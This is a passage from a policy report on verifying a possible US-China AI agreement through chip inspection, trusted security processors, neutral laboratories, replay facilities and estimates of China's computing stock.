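| 10 percent | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1 percent | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | $900 million |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every alteration they examine under the microscope. If they recognised only half, the chance of detecting tampering by inspecting 300 chips, with 1 percent of the shipment altered, would fall to about 78 percent. If they couldn't see the alteration at all, they could destroy the whole shipment without finding it.

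The laboratory also has to examine each chip completely, and modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by working on many copies at once, each stripped down to a different layer. This finds a flaw common to every chip faster but is less likely to catch a rare one. With 300 chips divided among 100 layers, inspectors would examine each layer in only three chips, and would have about a 3 percent chance of catching a one-layer alteration present in 1 percent of chips. They could instead examine only the security circuits in every sampled chip, if they were confident that nothing elsewhere on the chip could interfere with those circuits.

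Sampling works best against an adversary who needs many altered chips. A Chinese operator hiding a large training run might have to falsify reports from thousands of chips, while an American agency trying to steal a model might need to alter only one. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives the example of a single modified device inside a group of AI chips that exchange unencrypted data. If one chip in a shipment of 100,000 were altered, a sample of 300 would have a 0.3 percent chance of including it. Even if every sampled chip passed, inspectors could not be certain about the rest, because there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical without destroying them.

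A larger sample doesn't help inspectors find a flaw built into every chip, because all the copies would match each other. If the flaw were in the design, they would match the layout too. Inspectors could overlook the altered circuit even though it was in the first chip they examined, because they would have nothing clean to compare it with. To find it, they would have to work out what the circuit does by reading the design and testing it. Beijing has most reason to fear this kind of flaw from an American designer, since Nvidia wouldn't need to tamper secretly with a few chips if it could put the same function in all of them.

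After delivery, the host should choose which chips to inspect, so that the seller can't send clean chips for inspection and altered ones for use. Washington would want its own random checks later, because a Chinese laboratory could have altered a chip that was sound on arrival.

### Making the trusted part simpler

Much of this difficulty comes from the complexity of AI chips, but a verification device can be simpler. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that inspectors can reliably photograph single-layer chips made with much older, coarser processes. Such chips are slow, so they suit a meter or a device that checks signatures better than one that must keep up with the traffic between AI chips.

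Designers of nuclear inspection equipment have gone further. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a detector whose whole signal path consists of about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each around a centimetre in size. Inspectors can X-ray, test or cut open every part and compare it with an agreed circuit diagram. According to the paper, current techniques cannot confirm that a digital chip with millions of transistors contains no undeclared logic. Someone could still slip a malicious part into the detector during manufacture or shipping, but inspectors would have a realistic chance of finding it.

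Nobody could build an AI chip this way. But negotiators could treat the chip as suspect and keep the part that both sides must trust as small as possible, as Cankaya and colleagues do with their gateway.

### Three ways to a design both sides trust

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares ways to obtain a trusted FlexHEG, the secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip. The parties could vet an existing commercial design, adopt an open-source one or create a new one together.

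Vetting an existing design looks like the fastest route, but commercial security features are often closely tied to the rest of the maker's proprietary system, which makes them hard for other manufacturers to copy. Their designers usually planned for thieves and dishonest customers rather than a hostile state, and worked under pressure to release the next chip. If the design were Nvidia's, Chinese inspectors would also have to read files that the company guards closely.

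An open-source design avoids most of that problem because the files are already public. OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust, and Caliptra, which Nvidia helped found, is a similar project for data-centre chips. seL4 is a small operating-system core whose developers published a mathematical proof in 2009 that its code meets its specification. The two governments could pay rewards to anyone who found a flaw, which would attract more hostile testing than either could organise alone. Open-source processors are far less powerful than AI chips, but a device that only records and signs doesn't need that power.

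But publishing a design doesn't guarantee that outsiders will spot a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator in an American standard. In 2007, about a year after its publication, two cryptographers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in it could have kept a secret that made its output predictable. Readers could not tell from the standard how the constants had been chosen. Many people suspected the National Security Agency, and the American standards body withdrew the generator in 2014. Baker and colleagues also warn that a maker could include a genuine open-source root of trust as a decoy while another part of the chip performs its function.

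A new joint design deals more directly with such suspicions, because each side has to justify every choice to the other. If a constant has no convincing explanation, the parties can replace it, perhaps with one generated from random numbers that both supply. But a joint design would take time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers, and two to five years for new AI chips with stronger security, including the time for them to replace old ones. These estimates are more optimistic than Ansari's, and none of them allows for the time two governments would need to negotiate each line of a specification.

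The three routes can be combined. Aarne and Petrie would probably adapt existing work for the processor's logic and software, where mathematical proof is practical, and have both sides design the enclosure together, because engineers have no comparable way to prove that a physical seal will hold. This plan seems the most sensible because it would be quicker than starting from nothing and would concentrate diplomatic effort on the enclosure, the component Washington most needs to trust once the device is in China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has set up a laboratory for such hardware. The laboratory expected to release its first design profile in late 2026.

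### What joint work could give away

Joint design has its own risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) warns that a partner could plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure or learn sensitive information from the work. A Chinese engineer might add a weakness that later let Chinese operators forge reports, or an American might add one for spying. The paper still concludes that verification is one of the more suitable areas of AI safety for rivals to work on together. American and Soviet scientists did this during the Cold War, when they tested methods for monitoring nuclear explosions in each other's countries.

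The American objection to letting China check for American backdoors is strongest when China would inspect Nvidia's own designs. The design files could help Chinese companies build competing chips, and a full check of manufacturing could also reveal TSMC's methods. Chinese inspectors who found a flaw wouldn't have to report it, and Beijing could use it to break into American data centres, which run the same chips.

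Baker and colleagues reply that much of the design of leading AI chips has reportedly been stolen already, so disclosure might do less harm than it first appears. That argument has some force, but it would be unpopular in Congress, and a complete, current set of files would be more useful to a competitor than whatever has leaked. Better-tested products would partly compensate Nvidia.

A narrower disclosure might be acceptable. Nvidia could reveal only the security circuits and their firmware, in a guarded room from which nobody could take copies. Microsoft already shows governments its source code this way, and opened a centre for this in Beijing in 2016. The decoy problem would make this difficult, because Chinese inspectors would want to know that no circuit in the undisclosed part of the chip could read the signing key or bypass the security functions. To check that, they would need to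 see at least the connections between the two parts. I expect that negotiators discussing a vendor-built mechanism would spend a long time on how much of the chip to disclose.

If joint design proved impossible, each side could build its own processor to the same specification. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through both and locking the device if their outputs differ. If either side used a backdoor in its own processor, the other processor would expose it. They think the extra cost would be tolerable, perhaps a rise from 5 to 10 percent of the AI chip's price. But the automatic lock would again give each government an off switch, since either could stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a gentler variant, in which the prover, the verifier and a credible third party each supply a system that computes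 the same hashes, and a mismatch alerts everyone. That would suit Beijing better, since the computing would continue while the parties investigated.

### Neutral laboratories

A third party could hold the design files so that China never received them. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing manufacturing data that protect trade secrets. Nvidia would give such an authority its files, China would send it randomly chosen chips, and the authority would tell China whether the chips matched the files and whether it had found any hidden functions.

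Beijing would then have to trust the laboratory doing the inspection. Even friendly governments are cautious about trusting each other's laboratories. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, members generally recognise each other's certificates only up to the second of seven levels of assurance, and China is not a member.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a better model because it doesn't depend on one laboratory. When inspectors send a sample away, at least two designated laboratories must analyze it, and the inspected country may keep a portion. China and the United States both have laboratories that have passed the convention's proficiency tests. Under a chip regime, inspectors could likewise send chips from the same shipment to a Chinese laboratory, an American one and one elsewhere. But each laboratory would examine a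 different chip, not a portion of the same sample, so conflicting results might mean that one chip had been altered rather than that a laboratory had made a mistake.

American law shows a likely obstacle to testing chips at a neutral laboratory. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it barred inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories and allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If Washington insisted on similar exceptions for AI chips, Beijing would presumably want them too, and the laboratory would have little to examine.

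### Which countries could serve

A suitable third country would need specialists who can take apart an advanced chip, and enough independence to report an unwelcome result to either government. Few countries clearly have both. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have much of the expertise, but all of them rely heavily on the United States for their defence, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory, so it could hardly accept Taiwan as an independent certifier. Singapore has good relations with both governments, but it has been at the centre of chip-smuggling allegations. Switzerland is formally neutral, but its neutrality did not prevent the CIA from secretly owning the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG.

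A neutral country's computers would mostly come from the same companies as everyone else's. Scher and Thiergart name Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel as suppliers that might have introduced vulnerabilities into a shared data centre. Moving an Nvidia server to Geneva wouldn't remove a backdoor it left the factory with. The host country would also need American export licences for the newest chips and American companies for repairs, which would give Washington some leverage over the host.

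There may be no single suitable country, but a panel of laboratories could work. Each government could nominate one laboratory, and the two could agree on a third. If the laboratories published their test methods, outsiders could repeat the tests on chips they had bought themselves. A panel would protect Nvidia's confidential files less well, because each additional laboratory is another place from which they could leak.

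### Inspectors in data centres

Inspectors at a data centre can establish which equipment is present and how it connects, though they can't see what is inside a chip. They would count the chips, trace the cables, seal the monitoring devices and install cameras. *Verification for International AI Governance* expects most of this work at the start, with later visits when the owner replaces equipment, when the other side challenges something, or at random. Between visits, a device could answer a signed message every few seconds. Taking it to a laboratory would then leave a gap in the replies, which inspectors could check against the camera footage and power readings.

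An ordinary visit should reveal little beyond the layout and the number of chips. If the data centre stood on a military base, however, inspectors might notice things unrelated to AI. Inspection would therefore be easier for both governments if they kept large AI clusters away from sensitive sites, which they would have to decide before construction.

Some disputes might need a human to look at code or data. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests an assessor who examines the material inside a sealed facility and reports only "compliant" or "not compliant", perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside. The assessor would still remember the material, so possible precautions range from a ban on working for governments or AI companies for some years to living in isolation for the same period. Scher and Thiergart point out that if AI is advancing quickly, the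 secrets may be obsolete within months or a couple of years, so the isolation might not have to last long. Even so, these would be unusual working conditions, and automated checks would have to settle nearly all cases.

### A replay facility on neutral ground

The replay facility, which reruns samples of the declared work, needs more protection than a chip laboratory because it handles the models themselves. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a version in which a neutral state or an international institution runs the building, both governments inspect and monitor it, and nothing enters or leaves without the consent of both. Each government might also be able to wipe every memory device in the building if somebody attacked it. Wiping them would destroy only copies and affect nothing outside the facility, so Beijing should find this power much easier to accept than a switch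 on its own chips.

The facility could have no network connection. Couriers would bring encrypted data on disks and deliver the keys separately, and only the verdict would leave. This would greatly reduce the problem of common suppliers. A backdoor in an Nvidia chip could copy a Chinese model as it ran, but the copy could get out only if someone had smuggled in a transmitter or could carry out a disk.

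Isolation wouldn't stop a backdoor from falsifying the result. Suppose China is checking an American declaration, and the replay chips contain an American Trojan that reports a match regardless of the output. The facility could guard against this by withholding the expected hash from the chips. The chips would then have to produce the output from the declared model and inputs, and a much simpler device, which both sides had inspected, would compare the hashes. An American operator might still attempt a much more elaborate fraud by hiding the expected output in the input data for the Trojan to find, so the parties would need to examine the inputs as well.

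The two governments could also station staff at the facility. Scher and Thiergart suggest that on-site staff with limited outside contact might make up for weaker chip security, and estimate that a mutually trusted data centre would take one to six years. *Verification for International AI Governance* says construction could plausibly start at once, but that the hardest security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Having several facilities in different countries would prevent any one host from shutting down the system to win concessions. A pilot could begin with models that are already public, to test the procedures without risking either side's secrets.

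### China's record with international inspectors

China has let international inspectors into nuclear and chemical sites for decades. Under its 1988 safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), China gives the agency a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. China's additional protocol took effect in 2002, before that of any other recognised nuclear-weapon state, but it mainly requires China to report its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

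China's voluntary safeguards agreement with the IAEA is a weak precedent for AI. China decides which facilities go on the list and can remove them, and the agreement doesn't cover its weapons programme. The IAEA can confirm that nuclear material at a listed plant hasn't gone missing, but it has no mandate to look for undeclared plants in China. An AI agreement on those terms would leave out the clusters Washington cared about most. The United States has a similar voluntary agreement, so neither government could cite its own as proof that it accepts full inspection.

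The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what an AI agreement would need. The United States and China both ratified it in April 1997, its rules apply equally to both, and inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. In China, inspectors also check that Japan is destroying the chemical weapons its forces abandoned there in the Second World War, which suits Beijing politically.

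The convention also gives host countries rights over foreign inspectors and their equipment, and Beijing could ask for similar rights in an AI agreement. A country can reject individual inspectors in advance. When a team arrives, the host may examine its instruments in the team's presence and exclude any that don't match the approved description. China has therefore worked for years under a system in which foreign inspectors bring their own instruments and the host checks them first. However, this check only confirms that the equipment matches what was approved, and would not find a Trojan inside a chip.

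Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspect site, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member executive council vote to stop it. China accepted that rule, but no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how Beijing would behave if inspectors arrived at a site it wanted to protect. During the negotiations on the nuclear test ban, China pressed for a higher barrier to inspections, and the 1996 treaty requires 30 of 51 council members to approve an on-site inspection. China and the United States have both signed that treaty but not ratified it. China hosts some of the treaty's monitoring stations, and the first Chinese station was certified in 2016.

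In all these cases the inspectors work for an international body, and American officials have no right to enter on their own. This favours a third-party inspectorate for AI. But chemical inspection also depends on privacy protections for the host, some of which would be hard to carry over. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present, and log off its computers. An AI inspectorate could adopt the limit on analysis almost unchanged, by reporting only a pass or fail. It could not let the host log off the computers, because it would be there to inspect them.

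## Putting equivalent mechanisms on Chinese-made chips

Suppose Nvidia and the other American designers built a reporting mechanism into every chip they sold, and both governments agreed to rely on it. Beijing would receive reports on nearly all the large AI clusters in the United States, which run almost entirely on American chips. Washington would receive reports on perhaps half of the computing in mainland China, because the rest runs on chips without the mechanism, made by Huawei and about a dozen smaller Chinese companies. Beijing would still dislike the arrangement, because both governments' reports would depend on American keys. Both governments therefore have reasons to want an equivalent mechanism on Chinese chips.

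### How much of China's computing is American

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, is one of the most detailed public counts. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by an Nvidia H100's.

| Source of computing | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
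| --- | --- | --- |
| American chips bought legally, in mainland China | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| American chips smuggled into mainland China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A vendor-built mechanism would cover only the American-made share of China's computing. The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in mainland China, of which 912,000 are American-made, so about half would not be covered. The American-made share could be anywhere from 37 to 76 percent, depending on where the numbers of smuggled and Chinese-made chips fall within their ranges.

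That calculation assumes that smuggled chips would report, but their owners could simply keep them offline. The coverage then depends on which chips answer:

| Computing counted | American chips that report | Seen | Unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainland China | All | 50% | 50% |
| Mainland China | Only those bought legally | 25% | 75% |
| Mainland China and rented abroad | All | 68% | 32% |
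| Mainland China and rented abroad | All except smuggled chips | 52% | 48% |

The last two rows assume that all the rented chips are American. Even the 25 percent is too high for today's hardware, because about a fifth of the legally bought computing comes from A100s and A800s, which Nvidia made before it introduced attestation with the H100. Smuggling may also be larger than ChinaTalk thought. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts it at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, which would raise the American share in mainland China to 55 percent but lower the share that reports. Epoch AI notes that reselling such chips is not illegal in China. Beijing could therefore declare them if Washington promised not to pursue the buyers.

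The American share of China's AI chip market is falling. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites figures from the market research firm IDC showing that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 percent from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. But 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's total. That total is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement in May that it had earned nothing from the H200 in China, and it could include much weaker chips. Unit counts like these are therefore a better guide to the direction of the market than to how much computing power each company supplied.

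Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent on paper to 880,000 H100s and nearly as much computing power as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. If these and the roughly 80,000 chips implied by Nvidia's licensed third-quarter sales are added to the stock, the American share in mainland China would fall to about 36 percent. Legally bought American chips would provide only about 19 percent. This projection is rough because it leaves out smuggling in 2026 and that year's output from Huawei's Chinese competitors. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the shift to Chinese-made chips to go much further.

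A government planning to cheat would care less about the average than about what it could do with its unmonitored chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, all from Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). A mechanism on American chips would not monitor any of them. Running at half its capacity, the site could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit for a training run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about seven hours. Huawei's less mature software would slow the run down, but it would probably still finish within three days.

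For now, the strongest argument for starting with American chips is that China's best models may depend on them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says participants at a Shanghai AI conference described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the leaders. Graylin found that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, which Chinese companies reached through partners abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in long-distance communication. Graylin's account is more convincing, since a training run inside one Malaysian data centre doesn't need a fast link to Beijing.

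Renting these chips is legal, although Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the American agency that polices chip exports began reviewing the practice in August 2026. Today a vendor-built mechanism might therefore cover more of China's frontier training than its share of the chips suggests. But an agreement that monitored only American chips would give Chinese labs a reason to move their most sensitive work to Huawei chips in China.

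### What Huawei and Hygon already offer

Huawei accounts for about 78 percent of the computing power from Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's estimate. Adding Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin brings the total to 96 percent. If those five companies adopted an equivalent mechanism on all their chips, and legally bought American chips also reported, coverage of mainland China would rise from 25 to 73 percent. Smuggled American chips would make up almost all of the rest.

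Hygon's server processors have security features similar to those on American chips. The processors descend from designs that AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016. Hygon's documentation describes a feature called China Secure Virtualization, which encrypts each virtual machine's memory and produces signed attestation reports using Chinese national ciphers. The chain of certificates ends at Hygon's own root key, so an American verifier would have to trust Hygon much as a Chinese verifier would have to trust Nvidia. The reports cover the server's main processor and do not by themselves show what Hygon's AI chip, a separate product, has run.

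Huawei documents secure boot for its Ascend chips, which checks firmware signatures at startup, as Nvidia's chips do. In 2024 researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory described Ascend-CC, a design that encrypts models and data on their way to the chip and attests to the task the chip performs. They tested it on Meta's Llama models. Ascend-CC has a similar purpose to Nvidia's confidential computing, but it is a research design, and the 1.25 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips in ChinaTalk's count may not be able to do the same. Washington should probably assume that many of the Chinese chips already in use can't produce useful reports, even if Beijing agreed to supply them.

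### A common standard

In the simplest form of reciprocity, every chipmaker would implement the same specification. Nvidia and Huawei would record the same facts about a chip's use in the same format and submit to the same tests. Aarne and Petrie envisage an international body that would start with a basic interim standard built from existing technology. The body would also oversee production, register factories and data centres, and decide which chips were powerful enough to be covered.

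Speakers Graylin heard in Shanghai made a similar argument about AI safety more generally, suggesting that rivals don't need a shared rulebook if they have compatible interfaces, common tests and rules for resolving conflicts. American law already allows some cooperation of this kind. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has let American companies share certain technology with Huawei in standards organisations, even though Huawei is on its trade blacklist.

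A common standard would remove the inequality but leave much of the distrust. Suppose Beijing ordered Huawei to make chips that left forbidden training runs out of their reports. The reports would still carry genuine signatures, so Washington would need a gateway, a replay or an inspection to catch the fraud, just as Beijing would if Nvidia's reports were false. Washington would also trust Huawei's Ascend chips less than Nvidia chips in China, because it trusts Nvidia but would trust neither the maker nor the owner of an Ascend chip.

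An accidental flaw would be easier to contain. If researchers found a way to forge Huawei's reports, Nvidia's would still be sound unless both companies had copied the same faulty component. The agreement would need a fallback for the affected chips, such as more frequent replays, or one bug could leave most of China's domestic computing unverified.

A standard that covered only reporting would not let anyone halt a machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design, FlexHEG, in which a secure processor beside the AI chip could block it from operating unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. Whoever signed the updates could then stop the chip by withholding one. If Huawei signed for Chinese chips and Nvidia for American ones, each government could mainly threaten computers built with its own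 country's chips, although Nvidia chips in China would still be exposed to Washington. If an international body signed the updates and needed American consent for each one, Washington would have power over Huawei's chips as well.

### Two processors on every chip

The second form would give every AI chip the paired security processors that Aarne and Petrie proposed, one from each bloc. If either side used its processor to hide a training run or leak data, that processor's output would no longer match the other's. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding.

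The arrangement depends on the small component that compares the processors' outputs. Each processor may see the model and its data, so neither can have its own connection to the outside, and only output that passes the comparison can leave. The comparison would have to cover a report's contents but not its signatures, because two processors with different keys would never produce the same signature. The hidden messages that Simmons found in signatures would therefore need a separate defence.

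Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting the comparing component with several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. A Chinese operator might know how to open the Chinese enclosure without leaving a mark, but would still have to defeat the American one.

When one processor in a pair fails, the device cannot distinguish the accident from an attack. Even if each chip's pair disagreed by accident only once in 50 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have five or six false alarms a day. If every mismatch locked the chip, some of these alarms could interrupt a large training run, because the other chips often have to wait for the missing one. Restarting a locked chip would presumably require both sides' approval, so either side could delay it.

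Either government could also use the lock as an off switch, which it could not do with an alert. With alerts, the parties could ignore scattered mismatches as ordinary faults and investigate only clusters.

### Enclosures built by the other side

In the third form, an American company would build the enclosures for AI chips used in China, and a Chinese company would build those for chips used in the United States. The choice of builder depends on who uses the chip, so the American enclosure could hold an Ascend or an Nvidia chip. Each builder would want to make its enclosure as hard to defeat as possible, because its rival would be the one trying to open it.

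A secret way into an enclosure would be of little use to its American builder without physical access to the chips, which at Horinger would mean getting into the site. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider this approach promising for enclosures. But an intact enclosure shows only that nobody has opened it, so it would not reveal whether Huawei had built the chip inside to give false reports.

Who could halt the chip depends on what the enclosure does when it detects an intrusion. A purely tamper-evident enclosure keeps a visible mark for an inspector and can't affect the chip. The FlexHEG enclosure erases the chip's signing key, so the chip could keep computing but could no longer produce valid reports. Petrie and colleagues also describe an optional response that blows microscopic fuses and permanently disables the AI chip. They would keep the tamper detector separate from the other electronics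 so that nobody could trigger it remotely. If Washington supplied the enclosure, Beijing would have to confirm this separation for itself and would be sensible to refuse the fuses altogether.

A false alarm could come from a power fault or rough handling during repairs. The host would say the enclosure had failed, and the builder might say the host had attacked it. Both sides should photograph and measure each enclosure when they install it, so that the builder is not the only one who can judge the damage.

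Aarne and Petrie warn against extending this swap to the processor that grants permission to run. A rival could deliberately put a flaw in the licensing mechanism and later use it to restrict the other side's chips in unexpected ways. Isolating the chips from the supplier is less reassuring here, because the processor has to handle incoming messages and could respond to a hidden one. China would face this risk with an American processor in Inner Mongolia, as would the United States with a Chinese one in Texas.

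The safest combination would probably be a common reporting standard, a pair of processors that can raise an alert but can't lock the chip, and enclosures that record intrusions without disabling anything. Even this would suit new chips much better than the millions already in use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that new AI chips with stronger security would take two to five years to enter service, which would mean 2029 to 2032 if work began in early 2027. Until then, existing Ascend chips would need gateways, power meters and replays. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether off-chip methods can cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

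### Whether Washington would accept Chinese mechanisms

Washington would probably give little weight to a report signed only by Huawei on what its customers have been running, because American officials seem to believe that Chinese companies evade the chip rules. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to develop or make them. In the summer of 2026, according to Stanciuc, the White House accused the Chinese AI company Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and gaining access to others through an unnamed party in Thailand.

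The American government is even less open to Chinese devices in American data centres. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an American computing stack built on American products, and for keeping adversaries' technology out of the energy and telecommunications systems that support it. In May 2025, the Federal Communications Commission had voted to stop recognising test laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries. In January 2025, the Commerce Department had banned certain Chinese hardware and software from connected cars, citing the risk that Beijing could collect data or manipulate vehicles remotely. Chinese regulators expressed much the same fears about the H20.

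Those measures, like Beijing's statements about Nvidia, concern commercial products, so they do not settle how either government would treat a device under a reciprocal agreement. The United States has also admitted a rival's instruments before. Under the Open Skies Treaty, Russian aircraft with Russian cameras flew over the country after specialists from the treaty's members had examined the equipment. Washington accepted this arrangement for almost two decades before leaving the treaty in 2020, accusing Moscow of violations.

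A Chinese-built hash processor in a gateway would be the easiest device to defend on similar terms, because it would have no control over the AI chips and the American operator could read and copy everything it sent. A Chinese processor built into every American server would be far harder to defend in Congress because it would sit next to the models.

Graylin found Chinese contacts willing to cooperate but doubtful that the United States would honour agreements. They asked for some companies to be removed from American blacklists, but not Huawei, because it had accepted that its listing was permanent. A common standard that depends on Huawei would therefore need an explicit American exemption for the work, separate from any broader easing of restrictions on the company.

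### Unequal stocks and unequal records

Applying the same rules to both countries would create more work in the United States, which has far more AI computing. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including China's own chips. With a world stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, that would be about 14.4 million in the United States and 2 million in China.

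If either side altered 10,000 chips to hide a training run, the altered chips would make up 0.5 percent of China's stock but only 0.07 percent of America's, counting each H100-equivalent as one chip. Washington would have to examine about 600 randomly chosen Chinese chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, while Beijing would have to examine about 4,300 American ones. An agreement that let each side inspect the same number of chips would therefore favour the United States.

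Installing the mechanisms would instead put the greater burden on China. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the average Huawei chip provides about 0.6 H100-equivalents and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9. If every chip needed its own security processor, Huawei chips would require six to seven times as many processors as Nvidia chips for the same amount of computing. Petrie and colleagues suggest that one processor could manage several AI chips in a shared enclosure, which would reduce the burden for Huawei's large clusters.

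China's chip output is also harder to count. Epoch AI has to infer Huawei's production from the memory available to the company. For 2026, it assumes 750,000 chips with ordinary memory, 430,000 with high-bandwidth memory from stockpiles or earlier smuggling, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 with newly smuggled supplies. Such estimates can change substantially. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI later estimated the same number.

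Huawei also bought more than two million advanced chip dies through shell companies before the American government found out, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing as a lower bound, partly because information about the country's infrastructure is scarce.

An official Chinese total would help only if its units were clear. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit arithmetic, but half as many if 8-bit.

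The American record has gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to particular companies and attributed only about a quarter of the remaining 4.5 million to China. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say.

If Huawei left a fifth of its 2026 output out of a declaration, the missing chips would equal about 176,000 H100s, more than twice the capacity of Horinger. A fifth of Nvidia's output that year would equal 4.6 million H100s, more than all the computing ChinaTalk thinks China has. Nvidia's audited accounts and foreign customers would make an omission of that size hard to hide, but Beijing would have good reason to check the American count as carefully as Washington checked Huawei's.

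## What each government would have to concede

The United States and China agreed to talk regularly about AI during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The Chinese text, the seventh point in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American text is in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which differ very little. Washington used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing promised it "in" November. Neither passage limits AI or provides for any verification.

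China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first AI dialogue with the United States had taken place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This setting might make it easier to trade chips for restraint, though trade negotiators may not be the right people to discuss firmware. It is still unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the incident channel, or what each government would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

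Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. American officials claimed two further commitments, neither of which appears in the Chinese readout. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump told reporters that he and Xi would draw up AI safety rules together (Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the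 military understanding would work.

Hardware verification would hardly help verify that understanding. A chip's records might show that a model had run, but not whether an officer had approved the strike it recommended. The mechanisms proposed for AI chips are suited to verifying limits on training and computing, and the two governments have not begun to negotiate such limits.

### Official positions on verification and control

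In response to the September agreement, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A strictly bilateral inspection agreement might be compatible with that position, but an international inspectorate probably would not be, nor would a standards body with authority over American chips.

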